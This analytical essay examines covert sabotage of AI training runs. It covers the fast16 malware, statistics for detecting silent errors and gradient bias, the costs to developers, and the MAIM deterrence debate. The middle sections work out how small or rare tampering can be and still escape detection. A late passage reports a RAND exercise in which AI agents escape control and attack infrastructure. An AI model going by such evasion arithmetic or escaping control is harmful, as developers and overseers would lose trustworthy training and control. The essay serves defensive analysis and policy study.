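Malware from 2005 shows how an attacker can defeat a comparison between machines. In April 2026, the security company SentinelOne described fast16, which tampered with high-precision calculation software. The Hacker News (2026) reports that fast16 predates Stuxnet, the worm that destroyed centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. The likely targets of fast16 included civil engineering and physical simulation software. According to SecurityWeek, SentinelOne believed that small but systematic errors could slow a research programme or gradually degrade the systems that engineers built.

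An engineer who doubted a result might repeat the calculation on another computer. Fast16 therefore spread to other machines on the same network so that they would make the same errors. SentinelOne's report, quoted in Security Affairs' *Fast16*, describes this as "reducing the chance that an independent calculation would diverge from the corrupted output". Repeating the calculation on a computer that fast16 could not reach would have exposed the error, but an engineer who checked only within the infected network could see several machines agree on a corrupted result and take it to be correct.

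The fast16 code is strong evidence of intent, because a program that secretly alters other programs' arithmetic and spreads to machines that might otherwise expose the errors has no obvious innocent purpose. The evidence of who was responsible, and what they wanted, is weaker. SentinelOne could not identify all the targeted programs and so could not determine what kind of sabotage was intended. In an independent analysis of the part aimed at physics simulations, Reversemode (2026) considers it plausible that Iran relied on LS-DYNA, a commercial simulation program, but that is an inference. Researchers do not know who wrote fast16, whereas in the ByteDance case the former intern's admission settles who was responsible for at least some of the interference.

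Fast16 targeted engineering software, not AI training, and the differences between the two help both saboteurs and developers. A conventional simulation usually gives the same answer each time, so rerunning it on one clean computer is enough to reveal a discrepancy. Training runs vary even without tampering, unless engineers have made them deterministic, which makes sabotage harder to detect. Engineers can also check a simulation by testing a physical part, whereas an AI developer has only a forecast of how good its model should have been. But a developer can save checkpoints and logs throughout a run and recheck them years later on machines built after the run.

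### How many silent errors are suspicious?

A developer that suspects tampering might start by counting silent errors. Lei's team measured about one incident per 1.94 million GPU-hours, so a 60-day run on 10,000 GPUs should expect

$$\lambda=\frac{10{,}000\times24\times60}{1{,}940{,}000}\approx7.4$$

incidents. If they occur independently at a constant rate, the number $N$ follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of 15 or more is

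$$P(N\ge15)=1-\sum_{k=0}^{14}\frac{e^{-7.4}\,7.4^k}{k!}\approx0.9\%$$

Fifteen incidents would justify an investigation, but this threshold is crude. A saboteur who doubled the number of incidents would reach it only about half the time, and one who added four, about 18% of the time.

The 0.9% also depends on assumptions that probably do not hold. If every bad chip caused exactly two incidents, for example, the chance of 15 or more would rise to about 3.5%. Counting defective chips instead of incidents would help, since a chip that causes five incidents would then count only once.

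Uncertainty about the base rate matters more. Lei's 18 incidents are consistent with a true rate as high as one every five days. At that rate, the run would average 12 incidents, and 15 or more would occur by chance about 23% of the time. A developer with an older fleet, or with a better detector than the one that produced the base rate, could easily mistake ordinary faults for an attack.

Even if the assumptions held, a 0.9% chance of so many accidental errors would not mean a 99% chance of sabotage. Suppose that one run in 1,000 is sabotaged, and that every sabotaged run has at least 15 incidents. Among 100,000 runs, 100 would reach the threshold because of sabotage and about 920 by accident. The probability of sabotage after such an alarm would be

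$$\frac{100}{100+920}\approx10\%$$

The one-in-1,000 figure is an illustration, since nobody has measured how often people sabotage training. If sabotage is rarer, most such alarms will be false. Engineers who see a high count should replay the affected steps and inspect the software, but the count alone is not enough evidence to accuse anyone.

### How long can a small bias stay hidden?

A developer who only counts incidents would miss a saboteur who makes a single change that biases every step. The developer can find that change by comparing a worker's gradients with their correct values.

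Suppose that a worker shifts one parameter's gradient by $b$ at every step, and that ordinary sampling noise has standard deviation $\sigma$. The developer knows the correct average exactly and records the worker's deviation from it. Over $n$ steps, the average deviation stays near $b$, while its standard error shrinks to $\sigma/\sqrt n$. The bias measured in standard errors is therefore

$$z=\frac{b}{\sigma/\sqrt n}=\frac{b\sqrt n}{\sigma}$$

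If the bias is one tenth the size of the noise, $z$ is only 0.1 after one step, and nobody could notice the bias. After 1,600 steps $z$ reaches 4, which noise alone would produce less than once in 10,000 tests. The K2 flagship trained for 450,000 steps, so 1,600 steps is about 0.4% of a run of that length.

How quickly the developer finds the bias depends on the reference:

| Reference | Time until a bias of $0.1\sigma$ reaches four standard errors |
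|---|---|
| Exact recomputation of the same batch | Not needed; one checked step shows a mismatch |
| The correct average gradient, known exactly | 1,600 steps |
| The average of 99 honest workers with different batches | About 1,616 steps |
| One honest worker with different batches | 3,200 steps |
| A worker with the same bias | Never |

In the middle rows, noise in the reference adds to the suspect worker's noise, so with $k$ honest workers the number of steps grows by a factor of $1+1/k$. The last row is the situation that fast16 was designed to create.

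Four standard errors is a reasonable threshold for a single measurement, but a model has billions of parameters. An investigator who checks a billion of them separately would see tens of thousands cross that threshold by chance. Raising the threshold to seven standard errors makes even one false alarm unlikely if the noise follows a bell curve, and a bias of $0.1\sigma$ then takes 4,900 steps to reach it. Real gradients take extreme values more often than that, so the developer would have to set the threshold from untampered data.

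A saboteur can stay hidden for longer by making the bias smaller, but also does less damage. In the one-parameter model, a bias eventually raises the loss by $b^2/(2h)$, where $h$ is the curvature. It reaches four standard errors after $16\sigma^2/b^2$ steps. Multiplying the two gives

$$\frac{b^2}{2h}\times\frac{16\sigma^2}{b^2}=\frac{8\sigma^2}{h}$$

The bias $b$ cancels out, so halving the eventual harm doubles the time until detection. With $\sigma=h=1$, a bias of 0.1 adds 0.005 to the loss and reaches the threshold after 1,600 steps. To stay below it for 450,000 steps, the bias could be at most about 0.006, which adds only 0.00002. Small biases across many parameters could add up to more harm, but an investigator with a reference for all those parameters would also have more places to find them.

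A bias that kept changing direction would not build up in this average. But its effects on the model would also partly cancel, so it would do less lasting harm. Exact recomputation would still catch it.

A saboteur who does only a little harm at a time must therefore keep doing it, which leaves evidence that anyone with a trusted reference for comparison can find. Without such a reference, a developer can watch a biased run for months and learn little, because the average it observes already includes the bias.

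A single act of sabotage can cause a persistent problem. For example, someone who removes texts from the corpus before training affects the whole run. A replay would not reveal the change, so the developer has to compare the corpus with a copy that the saboteur could not alter. The same is true of altered settings, a damaged checkpoint or a modified library. The comparison works only if someone saved the trusted copy before the change.

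## What degraded training costs a developer

Sabotage costs a developer money even if nobody identifies it. The developer may repeat part of the run, pay engineers to look for a fault, idle healthy machines it wrongly suspects, pay for permanent checks, and release the model late or settle for a weaker one. Accidental faults cause the same losses, so the losses from past faults give a first idea of how much damage a saboteur could do.

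The developer's loss depends largely on how early someone notices the problem. Hugging Face noticed after two days that its SmolLM3 model was weak, so it lost only about 18,000 GPU-hours when it restarted training.

### The price of one large run

Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, its chief science officer Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Some of these models advanced the frontier, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), adds that the total includes reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining in which a model learns from rewards. In a comment on the post, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since the claim covers only most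 of the models.

A run of $10^{26}$ operations is therefore a reasonable example of a large one. Suppose that each H100 GPU performs $4\times10^{14}$ useful operations per second, about 40% of its rated 16-bit speed. The run then takes

$$\frac{10^{26}}{4\times10^{14}\times3{,}600}\approx69\ \text{million GPU-hours}$$

At an assumed price of \$3 per GPU-hour, a training run of about 69 million GPU-hours would cost about \$208 million. A cluster of 25,000 GPUs would need 116 days to complete it, at \$75,000 an hour, or \$1.8 million a day. The 8 million yuan (\$1.1 million) that ByteDance sought from its former intern would pay for about 15 hours on that cluster.

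Every dollar figure in this estimate rises or falls with the assumed price of compute. Newer chips do more work per dollar, but the writer Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, saw signs that compute prices might be rising. Rent may also understate the loss, because a developer short of chips loses whatever customers would have paid for the wasted hours. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it.

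### Why rare errors cost the most to trace

Zheng and colleagues estimated the cost of repeating the training that a defective GPU spoiled at ByteDance, and the cost of tracing the GPU with the replay method that was then standard. They used records from engineers who were on call around the clock. The last column of the table applies their tracing estimate to the \$208 million run.

| How often the fault visibly disturbs the loss | Average steps until it does | Retraining, share of a run | Tracing, share of a run | Tracing cost in the example |
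|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of steps | 1 | 0.011% | 0.029% | \$60,000 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.020% | 0.29% | \$600,000 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.110% | 2.9% | \$6 million |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1.51% | 29% | \$60 million |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 1.51% | 290% | \$600 million |

Engineers cannot recognise the faulty machine until it makes another mistake. If the fault shows in a share $p$ of steps, they wait $1/p$ steps on average, so tracing costs about $0.029\%/p$ of a run. Clearing a healthy machine takes even longer. A faulty machine gets through $n$ steps without a visible error with probability $(1-p)^n$, and this falls to 5% only when

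$$n\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

That means about 300 steps for a fault that shows in 1% of them, and 30,000 for one that shows in 0.01%.

A developer would not spend \$600 million to find one faulty chip in a \$208 million training run. It would replace machines until the trouble seemed to stop, or tolerate the fault. The loss from the rarest errors is therefore whatever harm they do after engineers stop looking for the source.

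The retraining figures are probably too low, since Zheng and colleagues say the real overhead was much higher. A rare fault can spoil ten or more checkpoints before anyone notices, partly because it is hard to see in the loss. When the team altered a tenth of the values in a training run by 1% or 10%, the loss at first differed by less than 5% from that of an unaltered run, and the gap became harder to see as training went on.

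ByteDance's SDCHunter makes tracing cheaper because it does not rely on a change in the loss. It usually replays fewer than 100 steps and delays training by at most an hour. For the example run, an hour costs \$75,000, while tracing a 1% fault by the older method costs \$6 million. The rest of the search uses only a few suspect machines. Replaying a given number of steps on 64 GPUs costs 0.26% as much as on all 25,000, which would cut the \$600 million to about \$1.5 million.

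The saving is smaller if a machine makes errors in only one step in 10,000. Replaying 100 steps then has only a 1% chance of exposing it, so the engineers probably won't learn which 64 GPUs to suspect. A person who interfered that rarely would be just as expensive to find, unless the developer had saved hashes from the original run.

### Idle clusters, engineers and false alarms

Salaries are a small part of the cost. If ten engineers who each cost \$1 million a year spend two weeks on a fault, their time costs about \$385,000, the same as five hours of the example cluster. Their time may be worth more than their pay, since they could have been improving the next model. But the direct cost is highest when the cluster sits idle while they look for the fault.

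How long a cluster stands idle depends on the symptom. Wan and colleagues report that when a failure produces a clear error message, ByteDance notices it in about a minute and finds the cause in 2 to 15 minutes. A job that hangs may produce no message until a timer runs out after 30 or 60 minutes. One hang took more than an hour and a half to diagnose by hand, and one case of silent corruption took over eight hours of stress tests. Keeping the whole example cluster idle for such tests would cost \$600,000.

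These interruptions are common enough that a few extra ones could go unnoticed. Over three months, ByteDance recorded 5,506 hung jobs, 442 drops in computing efficiency and 148 cases of NaN values. One job on 1,000 GPUs started 28 times in ten days, partly because engineers kept changing the code. Even a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs that Wan and colleagues present as a success lost 3% of its time. If a saboteur raised the lost time from 3% to 4% in the example run, the developer would lose another \$2 million and might blame ordinary faults.

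Wrongly removing a machine costs little. When ByteDance removes a group of eight machines to get rid of one faulty machine, the seven healthy ones, with eight GPUs each, cost about \$4,000 a day at the assumed price. But developers can't replace every suspect machine in a very large job, because no cluster of that size has enough spares.

Stopping the whole run for every alarm would be much more expensive. The largest K2-Horizon model had 376 loss spikes, including those on abandoned branches. Stopping the run for an hour to investigate each one would cost \$28 million on the example cluster, or 14% of the price of the run. Investigating only the 40 occasions when the K2 Team went back further than the latest checkpoint would cost \$3 million. A saboteur could therefore waste the money of a developer that stops for every spike by causing many harmless ones.

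### What a slightly higher loss is worth

Sabotage that nobody detects causes no repair bill, but the developer gets a worse model than its compute should have bought. A scaling law, which relates loss to compute, can put a price on the difference:

$$L=E+A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

$C$ is the compute and $E$ a floor that no amount of compute can lower. $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to real runs. The second term is the reducible loss. If sabotage raises it by a fraction $r$, the model is only as good as an honest one trained with compute $C'$, where

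$$\frac{C'}{C}=(1+r)^{-1/\alpha}$$

For a 1% rise and $\alpha=0.05$, the ratio is $1.01^{-20}\approx0.82$, so the sabotage wastes 18% of the compute, or \$38 million in the example. With $\alpha=0.15$ it wastes about 6%, or \$13 million.

The two exponents come from the best-known published fits. OpenAI's 2020 scaling study found about 0.05, and DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study implies about 0.15. Both fits are old, and leading labs generally keep their current ones private. A developer that knows its own exponent can make a better estimate than an outsider.

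The floor adds as much uncertainty as the exponent. OpenAI's formula had no floor, while DeepMind's was about 1.7. Engineers measure the whole loss, so they need to know the floor before they can say how much of it is reducible. Suppose that sabotage raises the loss from 2.00 to 2.01:

| Floor $E$ | Exponent $\alpha$ | Rise in reducible loss | Compute wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.5% | 10% |
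| 1.5 | 0.15 | 2% | 12% |
| 1.7 | 0.15 | 3.3% | 20% |
| 1.8 | 0.15 | 5% | 28% |

With the larger exponent, raising the floor from 1.5 to 1.8 more than doubles the estimate. The fit with the smaller exponent gives the lowest estimate, although it gave the higher one when the comparison started from reducible loss.

These formulas also show that a rise in loss too small to notice can be expensive. A rise of 0.2%, the error in Marin's forecast, would move the loss from 2.000 to 2.004. That wastes about 4% of the compute with no floor and $\alpha=0.05$, or 8% with a floor of 1.7 and $\alpha=0.15$. In the example run, a saboteur could waste \$8 million to \$18 million while keeping the loss within the error of an excellent forecast.

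The conversion covers only pretraining. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's post, reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, 0.279, but their scores on a combined index of capabilities rose from 130 to 140.5. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on the index, compared with o3's 149. Kaplan attributes such gaps to reinforcement learning. Sabotage of reinforcement learning could make a model much less capable without changing its pretraining loss.

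### Delay

A slower run costs more because the developer has to rent the machines for longer. If one machine slows the example run by 20%, training takes another 23 days and costs another \$42 million. A 5% slowdown adds about six days and \$10 million.

The developer also loses time to its competitors, and lost quality can be expressed as lost time too. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. From these figures, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss was 0.761, so a rise of 0.2% would be about 0.0015. At the two rates of progress, that is worth

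$$\frac{0.0015}{0.022}\times365\approx25\ \text{days}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{0.0015}{0.156}\times365\approx3.5\ \text{days}$$

When progress is faster, a developer can recover a given loss of quality sooner. But each week of delay also sets the developer back further, because a week now brings an improvement of 0.003, up from 0.0004.

The change of pace is uncertain. OpenAI measured the loss on a small sample from its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Mowshowitz doubts this, but warns that losses from different model families are hard to compare because the models divide text into tokens differently and learn from different data. According to 机器之心, the capability index sped up much less than the loss did.

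A week's delay is hard to price. Anthropic's loss chart includes new models from April, June, August and September 2026, so a model that arrives a month late may lose half its time as the company's best. But Anthropic also decided in November to postpone pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. A planned pause wastes less than an unexpected one because the company can give its people and machines other work, while a run that keeps failing ties up both.

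### Misled research

The final run may be a small part of what a developer spends. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had the computing power of fewer than 4 million H100s at the end of 2025. If one of them had a million, the 25,000 GPUs in the example would be 2.5% of its capacity.

Much of the rest goes into research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an illustrative example of how a company might report its use of compute, with 64% for improving capabilities, 19% for serving customers and 7% idle. On those figures, a company with a million GPUs would use 640,000 for capabilities research, which includes experiments, data preparation and training itself. If false results wasted 4% of that capacity for the 116 days of the example run, the loss would equal the cost of the run.

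Bad decisions could do more harm than the wasted experiments. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% or 80% of AI progress to better algorithms, and developers find those by comparing training runs. Suppose a new method is one percentage point more accurate than the old one. In Rahaman's experiment, gradient noise lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on average. Similar noise could make the new method look worse than the old one if it affected only the new method's runs. A fault that lowered the accuracy of both methods equally would not change their ranking.

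Nesov guesses that methods new to Anthropic in 2026 make each operation about three times as effective. A developer that missed improvements of that size would need $3\times10^{26}$ operations to match the example run and would spend more than \$400 million extra. It is unlikely to miss them all, and it might find them later or learn of them from a competitor. The estimate is speculative, but it shows why a cheap experiment can be a more valuable target for a saboteur than an expensive run. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning need so much of it.

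### What protection costs

Most of the protections are cheap compared with these losses. The AEGIS detector, with its production overhead of 0.86%, would add \$1.8 million to the cost of the example run. Saving a checkpoint at every step, which ByteRobust does with less than 0.9% overhead, would add at most \$1.9 million. Recomputing the gradient for one in every 156 copies of the model would add \$1.3 million. Running every operation twice would add between \$6 million and \$29 million, which would be hard to justify unless the developer expected serious trouble.

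Accidental corruption alone may justify the cheaper checks. The example run would have about 36 incidents of silent corruption at ByteDance's rate of one per 1.9 million GPU-hours, and six of them would have visible symptoms. AEGIS would cost about \$50,000 per incident, or \$300,000 per visible one. That \$300,000 would pay for four hours of the cluster's time, and the stress tests that found Wan and colleagues' faulty machines took eight hours.

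A check is harder to justify by sabotage alone, because nobody knows how often sabotage happens. Suppose that recomputing gradients costs \$1.3 million and would prevent a hidden loss of \$8 million to \$18 million. It pays for itself only if the chance of such sabotage is at least 16% per run for the smallest loss, or 7% for the largest. If one run in 1,000 is sabotaged, the loss would have to exceed \$1.3 billion. The same check also finds defective chips, so preventing sabotage does not have to justify the whole price.

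Research is more expensive to protect than the final run. Extending AEGIS to all 640,000 research GPUs at the same overhead would cost about \$46 million over the 116 days, and it would still not detect altered data and settings. A developer could spend much less by repeating only the experiments that determine which methods go into the next model, using different machines and separately stored copies of the software and data.

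## Whether covert degradation could deter rival AI projects

A government might hope that the fear of such losses would be enough to hold back a rival's AI programme. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed a strategy of this kind in March 2025. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the doctrine of nuclear deterrence.

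### The argument for MAIM

The argument concerns superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. A state that alone controlled such AI might build weapons against which others had no defence, and a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded. Knowing this, no state would try to build superintelligence. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, quotes the proposed methods, which range from covert operations that degrade training runs to physical damage to AI infrastructure.

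Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) stress in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that nuclear deterrence threatens revenge for an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to make the AI project itself fail. They want states to agree on an escalation ladder of increasingly severe responses, starting with covert sabotage and moving through open cyberattacks and physical attacks to wider hostilities.

Covert degradation can deter by itself only if the saboteur can recognise a dangerous project in time, get access to it, do enough damage to matter, and do so repeatedly. The target must also understand that more sabotage will follow if it continues the project.

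### Recognising a dangerous project

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that states should act when a rival hands AI research over entirely to AI systems, a step they call an intelligence recursion. They expect the recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give others time to respond.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that rivals could agree on when an AI project had become dangerous enough to sabotage. A missile launch is unmistakable, but a developer can automate a little more of its research each month. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that improving a model's general programming ability also makes it better at AI research. There may therefore be no separate dangerous project for a spy to look for.

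Spies can also misjudge a rival's progress by measuring the wrong things. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, argues that chips and data centres are poor measures of progress when better algorithms can matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025 because it had needed far less infrastructure than its American competitors. A government could also overestimate a rival if it took chips bought for a national cloud service as evidence of a race to superintelligence.

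Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat of sabotage would push states to accept inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out its threat.

Covert degradation eases the problem a little, because an intruder who can alter a training run can probably also read its loss curve. But the loss curve only partly indicates what a model can do, as the Claude Sonnet models showed.

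### Access that defenders may close

According to Hendrycks and Khoja, most laboratories have lax security, and fixing it would slow them down and make them less competitive. AI Frontiers also describes security at Western laboratories as lax, but expects Chinese laboratories to be much harder to infiltrate. If so, covert sabotage is mainly an option for China, and deterrence is less mutual.

Better security could also make covert degradation impossible. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that deterrence would then depend on the threat of missile attack, which would be dangerously unstable. Supporters of MAIM therefore want states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. But developers have other reasons to install some of these protections, such as finding worn-out chips.

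Some rivals may not want to use their access for sabotage. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller suggests that China might let American companies take the lead and then copy them. Sabotage would work against that plan, because it would degrade the model China hoped to steal.

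### Delay is not denial

MIRI's main doubt is whether sabotage can do more than slow a project down. Developers watch a model's performance closely and can return to a checkpoint from before the damage. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. MIRI's essay also describes two tabletop exercises about superintelligence in which the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other covertly, but both sides kept going, only more slowly. MIRI acknowledges that two exercises are a small sample.

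Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* counts sabotage as successful if it delays American development by at least six months. A saboteur could hardly cause that delay by raising one run's final loss without anyone noticing. At the rates Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated for OpenAI's models, six months of progress lowered loss by 0.011 before early 2026 and by 0.078 afterwards. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss was 0.761, so undoing that progress would raise it by 1.4% or 10%. Marin's best forecast was accurate to 0.2%, so the rise would be 7 to 50 times the forecast's error. Corrupting the experiments that guide later models might cause a longer delay with less visible damage, but nobody has measured the effect.

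The saboteur could instead cause many small delays. Suppose that each operation costs the target ten days and that the target discovers one operation in five. Six months of delay would take 18 operations, and the chance that all of them stay hidden is

$$0.8^{18}\approx1.8\%$$

Once the target discovers one act of sabotage, it will look for others and close the route the intruder used. A state with several independent ways in could keep up the sabotage for longer.

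Delaney puts the chance that MAIM will slow AI development by six months at about 25%. This is the product of three estimates: a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that it would then act with enough effect, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The estimate covers every method up to nuclear detonations, so the chance that covert degradation alone would cause such a delay should be lower.

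Delaying a project can still be worthwhile, since it may let a rival catch up, but it gives the target little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection by Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, who argue that giving up a project leaves a state about as badly off as losing it to sabotage. A state that races at least has a chance of success.

A simple calculation shows how reliable the sabotage would have to be. If success is worth $G$, the project costs $K$, and leaders believe that sabotage will defeat it with probability $s$, then racing is worthwhile on average when

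$$(1-s)\,G>K$$

Sabotage therefore deters a project only if $s$ exceeds $1-K/G$. If the prize is worth 100 times the cost, leaders must be more than 99% sure that the project will fail before they give it up. Cautious leaders might give up at a lower figure, and MIRI considers this one of the better arguments for MAIM. If every successful act of sabotage also brought a punishment as bad as the prize is good, a probability of failure of about 50% would be enough. But the target would have to know that it was being punished, and why.

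Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined state. Escalating interventions would show the state how seriously others took its project and force it to divert money from research to defence. The amount diverted may be small for protecting training calculations, since the cheaper checks add less than 1% to the cost of a run, but vetting staff and securing networks would cost more.

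Formal models of the race give deterrence little support. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Both would grow fastest if they cooperated, but in a single round the dominant outcome is that each sabotages the other. This is closer to MIRI's exercises than to MAIM, in which the threat of sabotage is supposed to make its use rare. Repeated rounds and the possibility of a first strike make the rivalry worse in Root's model, though shared dangers such as misuse or loss of control could make cooperation possible.

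*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the race with a nuclear standoff. There, a first strike pays only if the prize exceeds

$$V^*=\frac{I+(1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

where $\pi$ is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate, $D$ the damage from retaliation and $I$ the cost of the attempt. With $I=1$ and $D=100$, the threshold is about 12 if the strike is 90% likely to work and 910 if it is 10% likely to work. In the AI race, the model assumes that the loser cannot strike back at all, so nothing raises the threshold. This is a good reason not to rely on the nuclear analogy. It does not refute MAIM, which relies on stopping the winner beforehand.

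### The price of cover

A saboteur has strong reasons to hide. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, but a victim that mistakes sabotage for bad luck has nobody to retaliate against. The RAND collection's editors recognise that this makes it hard for a state to deter covert attacks by threatening punishment.

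But a target that blames bad luck has no reason to change its plans. It replaces some chips, returns to a checkpoint and continues training. The table shows what a saboteur gains and risks as the target learns more, as inferred from the argument so far.

| What the target believes | What it will probably do | Risk to the saboteur |
|---|---|---|
| The failure was an accident | Repair the run and continue | Very low |
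| Someone sabotaged the run | Improve security and suspect its main rivals | Moderate |
| A particular state sabotaged the run | Weigh the project against further attacks, or retaliate | High |
| That state did so because of a particular activity | Consider stopping the activity, or retaliate | High, but the target knows how to end the attacks |

The target knows what would make the sabotage stop only in the last row. Deterrence depends on that knowledge as much as on the harm, because a threat gives a state a reason to hold back only if holding back will spare it. When failures seem random, the target expects them whatever it does.

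Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM does not need attribution, because a state can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out. They also argue that a rival can learn from early escalations themselves that it has crossed a line. The first claim may hold for covert degradation, but the second cannot hold while the rival mistakes the sabotage for a fault.

A saboteur could try to keep the operation partly secret by admitting it only to the other government, in private. This would deliver the warning without forcing that government's leaders to respond in front of their own public. But it would also tell the target where to look, so the saboteur would probably lose its access. The leaders may also want proof, since a state can claim credit for an accident.

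A claim of sabotage could do harm even if it were false. Delaney points out that China might falsely claim to have planted hidden code in American training runs, and the United States might then hesitate to trust its models with military work. A false claim works better for backdoors, which are hard to rule out, than for a general loss of quality, which the developer can test for.

### A threat without a confession

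A government could announce that it will disrupt any AI project of a certain kind, and then neither confirm nor deny any particular operation. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang take this approach in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, arguing that the expectation of sabotage may be enough to deter states from seeking supremacy. The announcement would give rivals a reason to hold back, which a disguised fault cannot do, and each operation could stay hidden.

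Such a threat also doesn't have to be exact to deter. Hendrycks and Khoja note that nobody knows precisely how destructive a cyberattack on the United States would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, yet no rival has used one to take down the power grid. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Russia does not know exactly what would get one shot down, but it would probably take more risks if it knew that NATO would never shoot one down.

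In both examples, though, the country that went too far would know what had happened to it. A state whose training run produces a slightly weaker model may never learn that the other side carried out its threat, so the operation does not make the threat more credible. Wildeford and Delaney worry that the United States would take a Chinese threat for a bluff, and Delaney recalls that China has issued many "final warnings" without much consequence.

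Past operations such as Stuxnet and fast16 could make the threat somewhat credible, because they show that covert technical sabotage is possible. But they don't show that sabotage restrains its target, and Iran went on enriching uranium for years after Stuxnet.

A general threat may affect how states use their models more than whether they build them. The political scientist James Fearon, in another chapter of the RAND collection, considers commanders who fear that an enemy has penetrated their systems. When something fails, they cannot tell whether the enemy or their own mistake caused it. If both sides have this doubt, each may be less willing to start a complex operation, which Fearon calls potentially "a mild force for peace". Fearon is writing about military networks, but leaders who suspected that someone had degraded their best model might also be reluctant to rely on it in a war.

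Threatening covert degradation also makes it harder to carry out, because a developer that expects hidden sabotage has more reason to keep trusted copies of its software and replay samples of its training. A state that still wants to act on its threat must then turn to methods that are easier to recognise and more likely to provoke a response.

### When an accident looks like an attack

If leaders believe that a rival sabotages training runs, they will also suspect it when a run fails by itself. In the earlier example of a run with an unusually high number of silent errors, the chance that sabotage was responsible came to about 10%, on the assumption that someone sabotages one run in 1,000. Suppose that a rival's public threat convinces leaders that the true figure is one in 20. Among 100,000 runs, they would then expect 5,000 alarms from sabotage and about 870 from accidents, so the same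 evidence would seem to show sabotage with probability

$$\frac{5{,}000}{5{,}000+870}\approx85\%$$

If the rival has done nothing, every alarm about sabotage by that rival is false. A project that finds the threat more convincing will accuse the rival on less evidence.

Leaders would most expect sabotage during a run large enough to alarm a rival, but such a run also suffers more natural faults because it uses more chips. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. A costly failure during such a crisis would be especially easy to misread.

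Suspicion is already high. *We're all going to die?* (Gunitsky, 2026) reports that China's state security minister wrote in September 2026 that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. An accused government's denial would not prove its innocence, since a guilty government would also deny involvement. The accuser might not want to publish its evidence, because training logs reveal a good deal about how a developer works.

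Even real sabotage could be blamed on the wrong party. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attack American projects, because it has less hope of competing with them. Mueller mentions that AI companies might attack their commercial rivals. The ByteDance case shows that an employee can disrupt training for private reasons, and a government expecting a foreign attack might not look for an insider.

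The attacker may be an AI rather than a person. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants advised the US president on a global cyberattack by AI agents that had escaped control. A key need was to identify who was responsible before the country decided how to respond to other states.

Several RAND researchers would rather make AI projects hard to disrupt than threaten to disrupt them. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes and also invest in resilience, since promises alone would not overcome their distrust. Frelinger and Mueller also favour resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), and do not try to restrict the pace of AI progress.

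For training runs, resilience would include checks that locate a faulty chip or an altered library. A government with access to the results could sometimes learn within hours, before it accused anyone, that a failure had an ordinary cause. Delaney lists weaker cybersecurity among the policies that a supporter of MAIM might favour, because it would let rivals see more and make cyberattacks more effective. But if intruders can also reach the logs and reference copies, a developer loses the evidence that could clear an innocent rival.
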